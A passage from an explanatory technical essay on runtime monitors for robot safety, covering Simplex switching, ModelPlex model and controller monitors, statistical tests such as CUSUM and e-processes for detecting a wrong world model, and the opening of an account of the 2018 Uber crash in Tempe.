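The proof covers any controller that obeys the two rules, but engineers may want to drive the robot with a neural network, or with other software that is too complicated to verify or changes too often. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, allows this. An untrusted controller proposes an action, and a switching rule checks whether the action is known to be safe. If it is not, a trusted backup controller takes over until the danger has passed. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) points out that only the switching rule and the backup are critical to safety, and that engineers can often keep both when they update the main software. For the example robot, the switching rule allows "cruise" if d ≥ 0.1v + v²/4, and otherwise the backup brakes.

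A shield does a similar job in a discrete model, such as a warehouse floor divided into squares. A program works out beforehand which moves could make a collision unavoidable, and the shield replaces any such move with a safe one while the robot runs. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) object that shields ignore continuous motion, so a guarantee about squares does not apply to a robot that takes time and distance to stop.

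Simplex rules and shields both use a model to judge the controller's decisions. If the floor is slippery, the condition d ≥ 0.1v + v²/4 is too lenient, and a switching rule that is correct in the model will let the robot drive into the obstacle. Mitsch and Platzer's 2016 paper notes that Simplex and related methods assume that the physical system matches the model. ModelPlex monitors can also trigger a backup, but according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), they check the rest of the model too and come with a proof of correctness.

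### Turning the proof into a test

Platzer considers which parts of the theorem A → [(ctrl; plant)∗] S a monitor should watch. If a sensor can measure the assumptions A, the machine can check them and switch itself off when they are false. Watching S is useless, because by the time it is false the robot has hit the obstacle. Watching the invariant v² ≤ 4d is hardly better, because once it is false, braking at 2 m/s² will no longer stop the robot in time. The remaining candidates are ctrl and plant.

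A monitor can check the plant by comparing two successive measurements. Call the earlier ones d and v and the later ones d⁺ and v⁺. The monitor has to determine whether the model has any run that leads from the first pair to the second:

⟨(ctrl; plant)∗⟩ (d = d⁺ ∧ v = v⁺)

The angle brackets mean "after at least one possible run of", unlike the square brackets in the safety theorem. The formula contains a loop, free choices and differential equations, so a robot could hardly evaluate it while driving. ModelPlex therefore reduces it to arithmetic beforehand, which takes three steps for a braking robot.

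The first step replaces the loop with a single cycle. This can make the test stricter but never more lenient, since a single cycle is one of the runs that the loop allows. The second step solves the equations of motion. After t seconds of braking at rate b,

v⁺ = v − bt

d⁺ = d − vt + bt²/2

The robot's clock supplies t, but no sensor measures b, so the test is whether any b of at least 2 satisfies both equations. The third step eliminates b. By the first equation, b = (v − v⁺)/t. Substituting this into the condition b ≥ 2 and into the second equation gives

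v⁺ ≤ v − 2t

d⁺ = d − t(v + v⁺)/2

together with 0 < t ≤ 0.1 and v⁺ ≥ 0. Everything in these conditions is a number that the robot has measured. In practice the second line needs some slack, because neither measurements nor models are exact.

Mitsch and Platzer automate the reduction with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, which simplifies the angle-bracket formula as far as possible. The arithmetic it cannot prove in advance becomes the monitor. When the robot's measurements satisfy that arithmetic, they complete the proof for the current cycle. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a state that satisfies A, and each successive pair of measurements passes the test, then S is true at the latest measurement. The test takes little computation, because the time to evaluate the formula grows only in proportion to its length.

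Generating the monitor automatically also prevents mistakes. In Mitsch and Platzer's water tank example, the program resets a clock to zero at the start of each cycle. Someone writing the monitor by hand might copy the condition t = 0, even though the clock will have advanced by the next measurement.

### Three monitors and their separate jobs

The test above is a model monitor. It runs at the start of each cycle and detects departures from the model that have already happened, without needing to identify the cause. The example robot has no variable for water, worn tyres or a sloping floor, but any of them can make v⁺ larger than v − 2t. The monitor thus works like McCarthy's predicate for "something wrong with the boat", but it can only detect things that affect the quantities in the model. Mitsch and Platzer deliberately let irrelevant quantities, such as the temperature of the water in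 the tank, change without an alarm. If the designers were wrong about which quantities are irrelevant, the monitor will not correct the mistake.

A controller monitor runs after the controller has chosen an action but before the motors receive it. It checks whether the verified controller could have chosen the same action, much like the switching rule in Simplex. An alarm at this point does no harm because the robot can still discard the action.

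A model monitor detects a departure from the modeled physics only after it has had its effect, and the robot may be in danger by then. A prediction monitor therefore looks one cycle ahead. It checks whether the invariant would still hold after the controller's newly chosen action if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount, which the designers must specify. Mitsch and Platzer state that without a bound on the deviation no controller can guarantee safety, because anything could happen between two measurements. A model monitor still works without a bound, but the fallback it triggers is only a best effort.

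Mitsch and Platzer demonstrated the first two monitors in a simulation of the water tank, with a controller that ran every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the controller chose an unsafe inflow. The controller monitor rejected it, and the fallback drained the tank instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds the simulation added an inflow of 1/20 that was not in the model, enough to raise the level by a tenth of the tank's maximum. The controller monitor could not detect this because the controller's choices were correct. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, and the tank did not overflow, which they attribute to the small size of the disturbance.

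They also generated monitors for earlier case studies, including a ground robot that avoids obstacles. The robot's controller monitor took about 23 seconds to generate and contained 108 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. They did not produce a model monitor for this robot because its equations of motion have no simple solution, and KeYmaera X could not yet handle such equations in angle-bracket formulas.

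### A simulated car with both monitors

Three years later, Bohrer and colleagues gave a robot vehicle both a controller monitor and a plant monitor, which checks the model's physics. The vehicle follows a path of straight lines and arcs to a series of waypoints, each with a speed limit. No vehicle follows such a path exactly, so they allowed a tolerance of 1 m in the model. They proved that the vehicle stays close to its path and obeys the limit whenever it is near a waypoint. They also proved that it can always reach the next waypoint, since a robot that never moves is safe but useless. The two proofs took 279 and 589 manual interactions with KeYmaera X, which filled in about 280,000 further steps.

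The VeriPhy toolchain extends the guarantee to machine code. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, it divides the work between two provers and includes a verified program that rechecks the proofs from KeYmaera X. This reduces the risk from the kind of tool bug that investigators found in other verified software. *From Timed Automata to Go* takes a similar approach to discrete controllers, combining code generated from verified models with runtime monitoring, partly so that the code can work alongside older, unverified software. Its models are timed automata, in which the only continuous quantities are clocks, so a monitor based on one could detect a late brake command but not a brake that grips badly.

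Bohrer and colleagues tested their monitors in AirSim, a driving simulator with more detailed physics than their model. They compared amateur human drivers with several simple controllers. Three were PD controllers tuned for different speeds. A PD controller corrects the steering in proportion to the car's deviation from the path.

| Course | Driver | Average speed | Controller monitor failures | Plant monitor failures |
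|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | slowest PD | 6.32 m/s | 0.1% | 8.23% |
| Medium turns | fastest PD | 12.6 m/s | 0.19% | 14% |
| Medium turns | human | 9.92 m/s | 1.14% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | slowest PD | 3.95 m/s | 1.0% | 3.95% |
| Tight turns | fastest PD | 4.69 m/s | 4.7% | 11% |
| Tight turns | human | 9.66 m/s | 3.61% | 21.1% |
| Wide curves | all three PD | 29.5 m/s | about 0.2% | 66% |
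| Wide curves | human | 28.9 m/s | 0.29% | 48% |

No run had a safety violation. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees applied most of the time, which is true of the PD controllers on the first two courses. On the wide curves, however, the plant monitor failed 66 per cent of the time. The theorem did not apply during those failures, so the proof does not explain why the car stayed safe then. Bohrer and colleagues acknowledge that the car brakes without its usual strong guarantee when the plant monitor fails. Mitsch and Platzer would take so many alarms as a sign that the model needs revising.

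The experiment also used no real vehicle, and its simulated sensors were perfect. "Safe" meant keeping to the path and the speed limits, and neither monitor checked that the path was clear. If there had been a box on the path, neither would have flagged a problem before the car hit it.

### What the recoverability theorems promise

After an alarm, the fallback has to keep the robot safe. Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper proves two theorems about this. In both, a fallback is any program that makes only choices the verified controller could have made. Braking is such a program for the example robot.

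The first theorem provides the guarantee that Simplex needs when the controller makes a bad decision. Suppose the invariant is true and the controller chooses an action that fails the controller monitor. If the fallback replaces that action before it takes effect, the invariant remains true after any motion that the model allows.

The second theorem concerns bad physics. It uses three successive measured states, which we can call 1, 2 and 3, and has these premises:

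- Every cycle of the model preserves the invariant.
- The invariant is true in state 1.
- The step from state 1 to state 2 passes the model monitor.
- The step from state 2 to state 3 fails it.
- The fallback acts from state 2.

The invariant is then true in every state the robot can reach from there by the modelled motion. The proof starts with state 1, where the invariant is true. Because the first step fits the model, the invariant is also true in state 2. The fallback then makes a choice that the verified controller allows. If the motion that follows satisfies the model's equations, the choice and the motion together form one ordinary cycle, and every cycle preserves the invariant.

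This theorem is weaker than its name suggests, for two reasons. First, the fallback acts from state 2, but the alarm sounds only in state 3, after the robot has moved on. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that such violations would be recoverable in the model if the fallback stepped in when they began. Second, the conclusion covers only motion that obeys the modelled dynamics after the fallback has taken over, and the alarm has just shown that the motion did not obey them. Platzer is more cautious in his lecture slides, where he writes that a veto of a control decision overrides it, whereas a veto based on the physics triggers the "best fallback".

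### The wet floor

Suppose the example robot is travelling at 2 m/s and starts to brake 1 m from the obstacle. The proof assumes a deceleration of at least 2 m/s², which would stop it within 1 m. But the floor is wet, and the robot slows at only 1 m/s².

After 0.1 seconds its speed is 1.9 m/s. The model allows at most 2 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.8 m/s, so the model monitor fires at the first opportunity. The fallback is to brake, which the robot is already doing. Stopping from 2 m/s at 1 m/s² takes 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m, but the robot had only 1 m when it began braking. It hits the obstacle at √(2² − 2 × 1 × 1) ≈ 1.4 m/s, a little less than half a second after the alarm.

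Every component worked as designed. The safety theorem is still true, the monitor correctly raised an alarm, and the fallback followed the verified controller's rules. The outcome is also consistent with the second recoverability theorem, whose conclusion applies only to a robot that slows by at least 2 m/s² once the fallback has taken over.

The delay would have caused a crash even if the floor had been dry from the moment of the alarm. At that moment the robot has covered 0.195 m and has 0.805 m left. It is moving at 1.9 m/s, so it needs 1.9²/4, or about 0.90 m, to stop on a dry floor. It would hit the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s.

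An inexact speedometer can keep the check from raising an alarm. Suppose the speedometer can be wrong by up to 0.06 m/s in either direction, though its readings here are correct. When it reads 2 m/s, the true speed could be as high as 2.06. The model then allows a true speed of up to 1.86 one cycle later, which the speedometer could show as 1.92. A reading of 1.9 therefore raises no alarm. The next step, from 1.9 to 1.8, passes for the same reason, as does every later step until the crash.

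Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper handles this problem by carrying a range of possible true speeds from one cycle to the next. By the second cycle, the model allows a true speed of at most 1.66 m/s, but a reading of 1.8 m/s means the true speed is at least 1.74 m/s. The ranges do not overlap, so the alarm sounds after 0.2 seconds. The method still assumes that the sensor's error never exceeds its stated limit, and detecting a departure from the model as slow as brake wear requires statistical tests. In Mitsch and Platzer's simulations, the monitors classified every step correctly with perfect sensors but made some mistakes with noisy ones.

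### Reserving the margin beforehand

A fallback must not depend on the assumption whose failure triggers it. The wet-floor robot needs grip both to brake and to swerve, so it needs another fallback for a loss of grip. A padded bumper that makes a collision at 1.4 m/s harmless would work on any floor. A fallback that does not depend on the failed assumption may still depend on others. Stopping, for example, is usually safe in a warehouse but can be dangerous in traffic.

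The other remedy is for the robot to keep more distance before it detects any problem. The extra distance it needs depends on how long the departure from the model lasts. If the floor is wet for a single cycle of 0.1 seconds and then dry, the robot has to start braking about 1.1 m from the obstacle instead of 1 m. A prediction monitor can enforce this margin because it predicts one cycle ahead. If the whole floor is wet, the robot has to start braking at 2 m, and predicting one cycle ahead is not enough. The designers then have to put the wet-floor braking rate of 1 m/s² into the model and prove the controller safe again.

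That makes the robot slower on every floor, wet or dry. At 1 m from the obstacle, for instance, it may go at most 1.4 m/s instead of 2 m/s. Bohrer and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their simulations, where the more aggressive controllers broke the model's assumptions more often.

The robot could partly avoid this problem by testing the floor early. While it cruises, its measurements contain no information about grip, so even a perfect model monitor cannot check the braking assumption. If it brakes for 0.1 seconds when it is 3 m from the obstacle, it will detect the wet floor from the same reading of 1.9 m/s while it is still 2.8 m away, and it needs 1.8 m to stop at 1 m/s². This works if the floor is no more slippery further on. On ice that allowed braking at only 0.1 m/s², the robot would need 20 m to stop from 2 m/s, so the test would come too late.

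## A brake that wears slowly: statistical tests for a wrong model

The robot's monitors compare each new measurement with a limit, so a small but lasting departure from the model can stay within that limit for months. Brake wear is a typical case. Suppose that with good brakes the robot slows at 2.3 m/s² on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² from one stop to the next. After each stop it computes a braking error:

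x = (2.3 − measured deceleration) / 0.1

A positive error means the robot braked less hard than predicted. In the world model, the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Wear then lowers the average deceleration to 2.25 m/s², which shifts the mean error to 0.5.

No single reading looks impossible under the old model. Errors above 2 occur in 2.3 per cent of stops with good brakes and in 6.7 per cent with worn ones. The wear still matters, because the safety proof assumes a deceleration of at least 2 m/s². Deceleration falls below that when the error exceeds 3, which happens about once in 740 stops with good brakes and once in 160 with worn ones.

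### An ordinary test, repeated

The average of n errors from good brakes has a standard deviation of 1/√n. A textbook test at the 5 per cent level therefore rejects the model if the average is more than 1.96/√n away from zero. If an engineer chooses n in advance and tests once, the test gives a false alarm on good brakes 5 per cent of the time.

If the robot runs this test after every stop, each test is another chance for a false alarm. The probability of at least one is about 8 per cent within two readings, 19 per cent within ten and 53 per cent within a thousand. Given enough time, a false alarm is certain, even if we count only the tests after 100 readings, 10,000 readings, a million readings and so on. Each of these tests uses 99 per cent new data, so their results are nearly independent, and with a 5 per cent risk each time, one of them will eventually give a false alarm.

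Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated tosses of a biased coin and recomputed an ordinary 10 per cent test as the tosses came in. The test's false-alarm rate quickly exceeded 10 per cent. An engineer could divide a permitted false-alarm rate of 5 per cent among all future tests, giving each one a smaller share than the last. But successive tests use mostly the same data, and this correction ignores the overlap, so it makes real changes harder to detect than necessary.

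### The likelihood ratio and Page's CUSUM

A better test starts from how much more likely a reading is with worn brakes than with good ones. This likelihood ratio is the height of one bell curve divided by the height of the other:

L(x) = exp(−(x − 0.5)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(0.5x − 0.125)

An error of 1 multiplies the odds of worn against good brakes by 1.45, and an error of 0 multiplies them by 0.88. These factors multiply across independent readings, so their logarithms add, and a reading with error x contributes 0.5x − 0.125 to the sum. The average contribution is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.125 with worn brakes and −0.125 with good brakes.

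The figure of 0.125 for worn brakes is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the worn distribution from the good one. It measures the average evidence per reading after the change. For a shift of m standard deviations, the divergence is m²/2.

Simply adding up the contributions would not work. After 1,000 stops with good brakes the total would be around −125, and it would take about 1,000 stops with worn brakes to bring it back to zero. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a solution, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which replaces a negative total with zero before adding the next contribution:

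C(n) = max(C(n − 1), 0) + 0.5x(n) − 0.125

Suppose the first five errors are 0.3, −1.1, 0.9, 1.6 and −0.2. The contributions are 0.025, −0.675, 0.325, 0.675 and −0.225, and the CUSUM goes from 0.025 to −0.65, 0.325, 1.0 and 0.775. The third value is 0.325 rather than −0.325 because the recursion drops the negative total. Dropping negative totals is equivalent to considering every stop at which the wear could have begun and keeping the one that best fits the readings.

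### Run length and delay

The robot raises an alarm when the CUSUM reaches a threshold. Even with good brakes, it will eventually raise a false alarm. Engineers call the average number of readings before this happens the average run length. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows that a threshold of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, guarantees an average run length of at least a million readings. For a robot that stops 200 times a day, that is almost 14 years.

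The price is a delay in detecting real wear. In 1971 Gary Lorden defined the delay cautiously, as the average number of readings from the change to the alarm given the least favourable readings before it. He proved that, for long run lengths, no procedure can do better than approximately

delay = log(average run length) / Kullback-Leibler divergence

and that CUSUM achieves this. For the brake, the delay is 13.8/0.125, or about 110 readings. The formula makes sense because the total has to climb to 13.8 and gains 0.125 per reading. It slightly overstates the delay here. A CUSUM whose threshold gives a run length of exactly a million, which is a little lower than 13.8, takes about 86 readings.

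The delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length, so false alarms can be made much rarer with a modest increase in delay. Going from one per thousand readings to one per million only doubles the delay, from 55 readings to 110. Small shifts take much longer to detect. If the mean error rises to 0.25 instead of 0.5, the divergence falls to a quarter and the delay grows from 110 to about 440 readings.

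In 110 stops with worn brakes, the robot has about an even chance of braking at less than 2 m/s² at least once. The test limits how long the robot drives with a wrong model, but the designers still need a margin that covers the stops before the alarm.

### Betting against the model

A more recent approach treats the test as a game. A bettor who doubts the model starts with wealth 1. Before each reading, she stakes everything and announces how much each possible outcome will multiply her wealth. The bet is fair if this multiple is at most 1 on average when the model is true. The likelihood ratio L(x) meets this condition, since its average under the good-brake distribution is exactly 1. If she uses it as the multiple each time, her wealth after n readings is the product of the n ratios.

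Her wealth is an e-process, a quantity that is never negative and that, if the model is true, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever one decides to stop. If the engineer knows how the worn brakes behave, no other e-process has a higher expected logarithm. *E-valuator* (2025) explains this and applies the method to the actions of AI agents.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often the bettor can get rich by luck. If the model is true, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To prove this for α = 1/1,000, suppose she stops when she reaches 1,000 or after n readings, whichever comes first. Since fair bets leave her with an expected wealth of at most 1, her probability of reaching 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. This bound holds for every n, so it also holds for a game without end.

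An alarm set to go off at a wealth of 1,000 therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever going off by mistake, even if the robot checks after every stop for as long as it runs. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses e-processes for this reason to detect when a vision system has lost the object it was following.

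If the brakes are worn from the start, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth grows by 0.125 per reading on average and reaches log(1,000), or 6.9, after about 55 readings. If the wear instead starts after 1,000 readings with good brakes, the logarithm has by then fallen to around −125, and her wealth is about 10⁻⁵⁴. She needs about 1,000 readings to win back her losses and another 55 to reach the threshold. The alarm therefore comes about 1,055 readings after the wear began, or about five days for a robot that stops 200 times a day.

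### A new bettor at every reading

This problem goes away if a new bettor with a wealth of 1 joins before every reading. When the brakes begin to wear, one of the bettors has only just started and has lost nothing. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, which dates from the 1960s, is the total wealth of all the bettors, and the robot can update it with a single multiplication:

M(n) = L(x(n)) × (M(n − 1) + 1)

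The bettors put in a total of n over n readings, so with good brakes the expected total they hold is also n. Shin and colleagues call a nonnegative statistic an e-detector if its expected value, whenever one stops, is at most the expected number of readings up to then. If the robot raises an alarm when the statistic reaches a million, its value at the alarm is at least a million, so the expected number of readings before a false alarm is also at least a million.

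CUSUM corresponds to the wealth of the richest bettor, and the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic to the total wealth of all bettors. The total is never smaller, so Shiryaev-Roberts reaches any given threshold no later than CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev-Roberts when engineers cannot calculate a lower threshold for CUSUM.

These procedures limit false alarms in different senses. The single bettor has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever raising one, whereas the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure will eventually raise one. With a threshold of a million, its chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000 during the first 1,000 readings, but a false alarm becomes almost certain over many millions of readings.

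Shin and colleagues also describe a compromise in which later bettors start with less money and all the starting amounts add up to at most 1. For example, the first bettor could get 1/2, the second 1/6 and the jth 1/(j(j + 1)). This restores the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The table gives approximate delays for the brake.

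| Procedure | False-alarm guarantee | Worn from the start | Worn after 1,000 readings | Worn after 1,000,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bettor | 1 in 1,000 chance ever | 55 | 1,055 | 1,000,055 |
| New bettors with shrinking amounts | 1 in 1,000 chance ever | 61 | 166 | 276 |
| New bettors with 1 each | one per million readings on average | 110 | 110 | 110 |

The last row is usually the best choice for a part that will certainly wear out, because an occasional unnecessary brake inspection costs little and the delay does not depend on the robot's age.

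### When nobody knows how large the shift will be

The calculations so far assume that the bettor knows how worn brakes will behave. If she bets on a shift of b and the true shift is m, the logarithm of her wealth changes by bm − b²/2 per reading on average, which is positive only if b is less than 2m. A bettor who expects a shift of 0.5 therefore loses money until the true shift exceeds 0.25. Real brakes wear gradually, so her bets would miss the early wear. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns more generally that evidence against a false model may never accumulate if the alternative is badly chosen.

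The usual remedy is to divide the starting wealth among several bets. Suppose the bettor puts a third each on shifts of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the true shift is 0.5. The bet on 0.5 then needs log(3)/0.125, or about 9, extra readings to make up the factor of 3 lost by splitting. In return, the bet on 0.25 gains from any true shift above 0.125.

The e-detectors of Shin and colleagues also work without an exact distribution for the readings before the change. For example, they tracked the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team, over eight seasons. They assumed only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points and that the team was losing by at least one point on average. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, their procedure detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for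 nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) covers the harder case where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown.

### Comparing new readings with old ones

An engineer who has no model of good brakes can still compare new readings with earlier ones. Suppose the robot has stored 99 errors, and four of them are larger than the newest. The newest error gets a conformal p-value drawn at random between 0.04 and 0.05. If the readings are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

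This lets the bettor bet without knowing the distribution of the errors. For example, she can multiply her wealth by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 for exchangeable readings and exceeds 1 when p is small. Her wealth is then a conformal test martingale, so Ville's inequality applies as before.

Such a test checks whether the readings have changed, not whether the world model is right. If the brakes were already worn when the robot collected its first 99 readings, later readings will look normal. The test can also raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as new brake pads that grip better than the old ones.

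Podkopaev and Ramdas wanted alarms only for harmful changes. Their procedure, designed for learned models such as image classifiers, compares a model's average loss (for example, its share of wrong answers) before and after deployment. It computes an upper bound on the old loss from a test sample, and a lower bound on the new loss that remains valid however often one updates it. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

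They trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it corrupted ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. An alteration called "translate" consistently caused alarms, though it hardly affects how well people read the digits. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently cause alarms. In a second experiment, with photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

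*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a method for the same task that is expected to detect a change sooner the more harmful it is. Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure needs the correct answers for at least some of the new inputs. The robot gets these without extra work because it can measure its deceleration after each stop, but a hospital that predicts infections may have to wait days for them.

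Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, tried to combine the speed of conformal martingales with tolerance for harmless changes. Suppose the robot starts to carry heavy loads more often, and heavy loads make its braking errors larger. WATCH estimates how much more common heavy loads have become and gives earlier readings taken under heavy loads correspondingly more weight in the comparison. If the errors still look strange, either the relation between load and braking has changed or the new loads are too unlike the old ones for reweighting to help. A second martingale, based only on the loads, helps tell these cases apart.

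In one test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients after 500 of 3,000 predictions. The prediction ranges still contained the true value at least the intended 90 per cent of the time, but the standard martingale raised an alarm. WATCH adapted to the change and raised no alarm. They also measured how many readings each method needed to detect a harmful change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1 per cent. The table shows averages over 200 runs.

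| Data | WATCH | Standard conformal martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 475–537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603–608 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803–813 |

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method was three to five times slower here, partly because it has to establish that the loss has risen and not just that something has changed. The gap was much smaller with restarts and an average run length of 20,000. WATCH then took 102 readings on medical spending, compared with 111 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, and was slightly slower than that method on bicycle hire.

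A proof about a monitor can have gaps too. The first four versions of *WATCH* contained a theorem stating that its weighted p-values are independent. In the fifth version, Prinster and colleagues report that the theorem is false as stated and give a counterexample with three observations. They added the missing assumption, that each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. They also note that the hypothesis in their experiments satisfies this assumption, so the practical claims stand.

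### Readings that depend on each other

Many world models describe processes in which the order of events matters. If the robot makes several stops in quick succession, its brakes heat up and grip less well, so large errors come in clusters. A world model that includes brake temperature may predict these clusters correctly. The errors are still not exchangeable, so a conformal martingale could raise an alarm even though the model is correct.

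The bettor can avoid this by betting against the model's prediction for the next step given everything that has happened so far. If the brakes are hot, she uses the model's distribution for hot brakes. Each bet is then fair under the model whatever came before, which is all that Ville's inequality requires.

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to the probabilistic models that engineers use in formal verification. Before each step, the monitor uses the model to assign a probability to every possible next state. Afterwards it scores the prediction, for example with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, counting 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others. After each step, the monitor outputs a range for the average expected score so far, and with high probability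 all of these ranges are correct. In tests on slightly modified standard models, the monitor took about 260 microseconds per step even with a million possible next states. A version that compares two models could often tell which was better after a few hundred observations.

A model estimated from data is almost certain to be a little wrong, so an alarm over any discrepancy would be useless. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models that give a range for each probability. With these models, a bet is fair only if its average payoff is at most 1 for every probability in the range. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows how to derive such ranges so that they remain valid as more data come in.

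Their running example is a robot on a line of cells. In the model, it moves in the intended direction with probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise slips one cell the other way. In reality, a wind from the left raises this probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. Suppose the robot always tries to move right, and the bettor multiplies her wealth by 1.1 if it succeeds and by 0.4 if it slips. The bet is fair because the average payoff under the model is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. In the wind, the logarithm of her wealth grows by about 0.045 per step on average, so she reaches 20, the threshold for a 5 per cent false-alarm level, after about 67 steps.

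A real monitor has to learn how to bet, and the time this takes depends on the information it uses. Kurečka and colleagues compared several monitors on a line of 13 cells, with a robot that tried to move left 90 per cent of the time. A monitor given the wind in advance needed about 130 steps. One that learned the probabilities separately for every cell and direction needed about 2,100, because it had to learn the same wind again in each cell. A monitor that used only Brier scores needed about 1,200. One that used the robot's coordinates, which let it combine evidence from all the cells, needed about 350.

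They then ran a larger comparison of 925 cases in 23 environments, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps for each case. When the model was right, no monitor exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. When it was wrong, their own general-purpose monitor, which divides its wealth among 300 betting rules, missed 5.0 per cent of the detectable mismatches. A monitor with a scoring rule missed 15.8 per cent, and the cell-by-cell monitor missed 21.5 per cent. A mismatch counted as detectable if a monitor with access to the true probabilities raised an alarm, so these figures leave out the subtlest mismatches. The researchers created all the mismatches by altering probabilities or adding wind, and real ones may be harder to detect.

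All these models have a finite list of states. But robots increasingly use learned world models, in which a neural network predicts the consequences of actions. Kurečka and colleagues mention monitoring these only as a future possibility. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) observes that current estimates of such a model's error are often static and assume that the data distribution never changes. He calls for methods that update the estimate during operation, but does not yet offer a test.

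### Changes that the tests cannot detect

A test can only detect changes that affect the statistic it uses. If the robot tries to move left and right equally often, in the wind it slips on 5 per cent of its moves to the right and 45 per cent of its moves to the left. The overall rate is 25 per cent, which is also the rate implied by the middle of the model's range. A monitor that uses only the predicted probability of each outcome will therefore never detect the wind, but one that uses the robot's coordinates can.

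Brakes can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a fault makes them grip harder when cold and more weakly when hot, so that the mean error is −0.5 for half the stops and 0.5 for the other half. The overall mean is still 0, and a bettor who expects an increase loses as quickly on average as she does with good brakes. She could detect the fault by betting on hot and cold stops separately, but only if someone has thought to measure the temperature.

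It may be hard to find out what the statistic leaves out when the world model is learned. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that such a model may compress or drop information about hazards, especially if it learned to predict only what matters for its task. Its predictions can then be accurate for everything they cover, so a test of them will find nothing wrong.

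A test also provides no evidence about places the robot has not been. Delgrange describes a delivery robot that has trained in the main corridor of a warehouse and then finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there, and even a thousand correct predictions from the corridor would not reveal the error.

Finally, the first abnormal reading may be the accident itself. If a brake cable snaps, all the earlier readings may have been normal. If the CUSUM for the brake is at zero, the first failed stop will not raise an alarm, because a robot that doesn't slow at all has an error of 23, which adds about 11.4 to the total, and the threshold is 13.8. A lower threshold would not help, because the robot computes the error only after it has tried to stop, and by then it has hit the obstacle. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*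 (2026), a survey of robot safety, likewise notes that monitoring provides limited protection when it detects a deviation too late. The robot needs a second brake to protect against a snapped cable, or the padded bumper that would also have helped on the wet floor.

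## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a pedestrian the software did not expect

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. She was Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (WLRN, *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, 2019). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's driving system was still in development and had no safety proof, but it had a world model, which predicted where everything around the car would go. Unlike the statistical tests for brake wear, which accumulate evidence over many readings to detect a wrong model, the software kept discarding the readings it collected about Herzberg.

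### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was crossing from the left. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 m from the central median and 107 m from the car. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. The table shows how the software classified her and what path it predicted for her.

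| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | several switches between vehicle and other | stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
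| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

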